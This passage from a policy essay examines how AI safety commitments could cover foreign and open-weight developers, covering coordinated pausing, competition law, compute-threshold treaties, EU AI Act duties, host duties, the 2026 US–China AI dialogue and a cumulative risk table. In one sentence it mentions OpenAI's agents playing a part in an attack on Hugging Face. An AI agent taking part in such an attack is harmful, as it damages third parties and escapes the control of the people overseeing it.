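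The main objection to a promise that takes effect only if every named company joins is that each company gets a veto. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the promise requires at least four of the five, the chance that it takes effect rises to 74%.

The lower threshold works well for accidents, because four careful developers reduce the total risk, but it works poorly for misuse of open-weight models if the missing company is the one that publishes dangerous weights. Companies can avoid some of this difficulty by making only the most burdensome promises conditional. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a small burden compared with a six-month pause, so companies have no good reason to wait for DeepSeek before doing it.

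### Coordinated pausing

A pause can also depend on what a model turns out to be able to do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out such a scheme in 2023:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and publishes no related research.
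3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and improves its safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause work when one company's model fails a safety test. In the weakest, only public pressure makes them pause. In the others, developers sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising. It would run the same tests on everyone's models, so no company would have to show its model to a rival. It would also tell the other companies when a model failed and decide when work could resume.

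The idea has wide support in principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous an ability must be to require a pause, or which models count as "similar". The second question could cause bitter disputes. If an OpenAI model fails a hacking test, Google will not want to stop selling a model of a different design that has passed it.

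A developer could also abuse the scheme. Alaga and Schuett note that if companies used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

Open weights are the biggest obstacle to extending coverage. Alaga and Schuett say that participants in their pausing scheme should not publish the weights of frontier models, so that they can still restrict access during a pause. Joining would therefore require Moonshot or DeepSeek to give up much of what attracts their users. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that, under the voluntary version of the scheme, a single developer outside it might be enough to cause severe harm.

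American developers could still use the scheme alone for a while without losing their lead, but under the earlier assumptions, four three-month pauses close together would use up a six-month lead.

### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty both restrict agreements that limit competition, and a joint pause could look like a cartel holding back supply.

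Companies can't safely assume that they would avoid the competition-law problem by each making a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, think this might work, but courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with one organiser as a single agreement among rivals, especially when each company joined because it expected the others to.

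Two European cases suggest which agreements between AI companies competition law might allow. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers with more than 90% of Europe's washing machine sales to agree to stop making and importing the least efficient machines, because it accepted that buyers and the environment would benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI agreement that sets a minimum level of testing resembles the washing machine case, while an agreement that no company will be more careful than the rest resembles the diesel case.

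Governments can also grant exemptions, and Alaga and Schuett point out that other industries have received them. An exemption would not force anyone to do anything, so a president who dislikes regulation may be more willing to grant one than to impose a binding rule. However, it would not help bring in a Chinese developer.

### A conditional safety treaty

A treaty would bind governments, which would then bind their developers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added their own, under which each member country would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the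 risks unacceptable.

The treaty is "conditional" because a pause depends on danger, not on how many countries have joined. It would undermine premise 3, since a member's developers would have to comply even if they had made no voluntary promise.

Much depends on the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a useful test because the company published the figures needed for an estimate. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word) of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

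6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table applies thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected from treaty proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and co-authors, the campaign group PauseAI, and two governments.

| Proposal or rule | Threshold in operations | Would it cover V3? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Yes |
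| Bilge | 10²³ | Yes |
| Trager and co-authors | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | No |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Not automatically |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | No |

Both official thresholds would have missed the model on which DeepSeek built R1. A lower threshold covers efficient developers but also many harmless models. It also goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review their threshold at least once a year.

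Governments may refuse to let an international network halt their own companies' work. China has a particular reason to hesitate because none of the institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are Chinese; they are in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A treaty among those governments would still be worth having because it would cover every leading American developer as well as Mistral and Cohere, though it would not cover Chinese developers.

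### Checking whether developers comply

All these agreements need some way to detect cheating. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would find it harder to learn what the chips have been used for, or whether a developer has split one training run between several sites.

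Establishing that a model is safe is harder still. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that low scores are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a bioweapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

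Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe. Under that rule, a model with ambiguous test results would be held back, whereas it would be allowed if inspectors had to prove danger. Many results will be ambiguous, so in an agreement between rivals, each government will suspect the other of using doubts to delay its companies.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which shares its name with Amodei's plan, called for tools to verify such agreements. Researchers have suggested chips that record large training runs, and secure rooms where inspectors could test a model without being able to copy it. Developing these tools does not require a treaty, and negotiators are more likely to promise something they know both sides can check. But a record of training runs would not reveal who is using a copy of Kimi K3 on a private server.

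### The EU's rules for foreign developers

The laws of a large market can bind developers that have signed nothing. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that sells access to customers in Berlin therefore has the same duties as Mistral. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. For these developers, premise 3 is at least partly false.

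A developer that publishes its model's weights still has these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public site for download as one way of putting it on the market. Kimi K3 would probably not count as free and open-source anyway, because its licence restricts large hosting companies.

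A developer might try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama 3.2 models. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. This helps with the danger, described earlier, of local products built on foreign models, although a small software firm can hardly assess a model as well as the company that trained it.

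Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025, including V3 and the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers are only months old. They should work best against a developer with paying customers in Europe and worst against one that releases its model weights for free and has no staff or property there, because such a company can ignore a fine.

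### Certifying whole countries

Trager and his co-authors proposed a broader form of market pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if their rules met a minimum standard and their governments enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

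Certifying countries counters premise 3 by giving governments a reason to regulate their own developers, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban gave countries a reason to limit CFCs. Once a country is certified, its rules cover every developer there, including start-ups unknown to foreign regulators.

Customs officers would find the ban very hard to enforce, however. They could identify an AI chatbot, but they couldn't tell whether a kettle's designer in Shenzhen had used K3. Members could limit the ban to AI services and products that contain a model, which would be easier to enforce but would cost China much less. China could also retaliate, and few countries could easily afford to lose trade with it.

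The United States might also fail the test. It has no general federal requirement to test models before release, and its president opposes international regulation. A certifying body would then have to either exclude the country with the leading developers or set a standard low enough for it to pass.

### Models that people have already downloaded

Governments can make a model harder to find, or to run at scale, by placing duties on intermediaries, although neither a European recall order nor a trade ban can remove it from a private computer. These duties weaken premise 1 because they limit how much harm reaches the signatories' countries even if the developer stays careless.

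Hosting sites could be required to wait before listing a new frontier model. A 30-day wait would give software companies more time to prepare than the four days they had between the published tests of K3 and the release of its weights. But Moonshot could still upload the weights to a Chinese site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and users abroad could download them from there.

Governments could require cloud providers to check who rents their chips. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running the model uncompressed takes at least 12 chips. Many ordinary businesses rent that many, so a provider that verified a customer's identity would not necessarily know which model the customer was running.

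If companies that sell ready-made access to K3 had to refuse dangerous requests and keep records, the requirement would cover most of the model's users.

None of these measures cover small models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision and roughly 14 when compressed, and the compressed version fits on a good gaming computer. Host duties are still useful if dangerous abilities appear in very large models first, because they then delay access to those abilities until smaller models catch up.

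### Recognising Chinese commitments

Governments could agree to treat the Chinese industry commitments as equivalent to the Seoul commitments, so Chinese developers might not need to sign a Western text. This would make premise 3 false without exposing DeepSeek to the political harm that signing might cause.

The two sets of commitments are not yet equivalent, mainly because the Chinese companies have not promised to withhold a dangerous model. If Western governments recognised the Chinese commitments now, nominal coverage would rise without any developer changing its conduct.

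Governments could recognise AI commitments one area at a time. Hacking would be a good place to start, since governments on both sides fear attacks on their own networks. Each side's developers would run an agreed set of tests, publish the results and withhold the weights of any model above an agreed limit.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying only on the other side's checks. Regulators around the world largely trusted the aircraft's American certification until two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The European regulator then did its own review before it let the aircraft fly again. Each government should likewise keep the right to test the other's AI models itself, which is easy with published weights and much harder with closed ones.

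### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

After President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due in November.

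In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The announcements from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week were vaguer. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how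 they would apply.

Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In any case, such an agreement would concern how armies use AI, not what developers release.

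The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear what, if anything, that round produced. In the days before the round, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. That is the right topic for anyone worried about coverage, because an incident channel does not make developers more careful.

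A channel also cannot help an American official warn Beijing about an accident that an American company has not noticed or reported. OpenAI was slow to recognise its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack and, by Australia's account, slow to report the Medicare incident. The American and Chinese governments would both need to require prompt reporting at home for the channel to be of much use.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks involves officials who already meet regularly and have the authority to make deals, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt work on safety. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions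 should involve humans, Bessent says*. China will find it hard to treat safety as a separate subject if the American negotiator also describes its models as the threat.

### Adding the measures together

The earlier example of seven developers can show roughly what each measure would add. Suppose the five signatories are all the leading American developers, and the two developers that haven't signed are Chinese. As before, the commitment halves its signatories' risk if they keep it fully.

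The table rests on three further assumptions. Without outside checks, signatories achieve only half the reduction they promised. Market rules cut the Chinese developers' risk by a quarter, and a recognised Chinese commitment with shared tests cuts it by half in total. The measures accumulate from one row to the next.

| Measure added | Gap it closes | Gap that remains | Yearly chance of an accident |
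| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American commitment alone | Some carelessness by American developers | Outsiders cannot tell who complies | 14.5% |
| Embedded evaluators | Signatories quietly doing less than they promised | A company that pauses loses ground to its rivals | 12.4% |
| Coordinated pausing, with an antitrust exemption | American companies overtaking one another during a pause | Chinese developers keep working | 12.4% |
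| Market rules and certification | Carelessness by Chinese developers that want foreign customers | Developers that give their weights away | 10.5% |
| Duties on hosts and cloud providers | Much casual misuse of rented models | Private servers and small models | 10.5% |
| Recognised Chinese commitment with shared tests | Most remaining differences in care, and new releases of dangerous weights | Secret breaches and copies already downloaded | 8.7% |
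| Incident channel | Slow warnings between governments | The accidents themselves | 8.7% |

Some measures leave the last column unchanged because they serve other purposes. Coordinated pausing makes it less likely that competition will push the total back towards 16.7%, the figure with no commitment. An incident channel limits the damage from an accident without making one less likely.

On these assumptions, embedded evaluators reduce the risk by about as much as market rules do, and they require no consent from anyone outside the United States. This comparison depends on how careless the Chinese developers are. If each Chinese developer started with an 8% chance of an incident instead of 4%, evaluators would lower the total risk from 21.5% to 19.5%, and the measures aimed at China would then lower it to 12.4%.

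The figures do not cover misuse of open-weight models, for which the measures rank differently. The first three measures achieve very little against an attacker who can download a capable Chinese model. Market rules and host duties deter some developers and stop some users. Only the promise to withhold dangerous weights deals with new releases directly, and it has to come from the Chinese developers or their government. For hacking, China's proposed export ban could achieve this even if the dialogue with Washington failed. Neither government has yet proposed anything comparable for Chinese weights that could help someone make biological weapons, so a negotiator who can make only one request of Beijing should ask it to withhold those weights.
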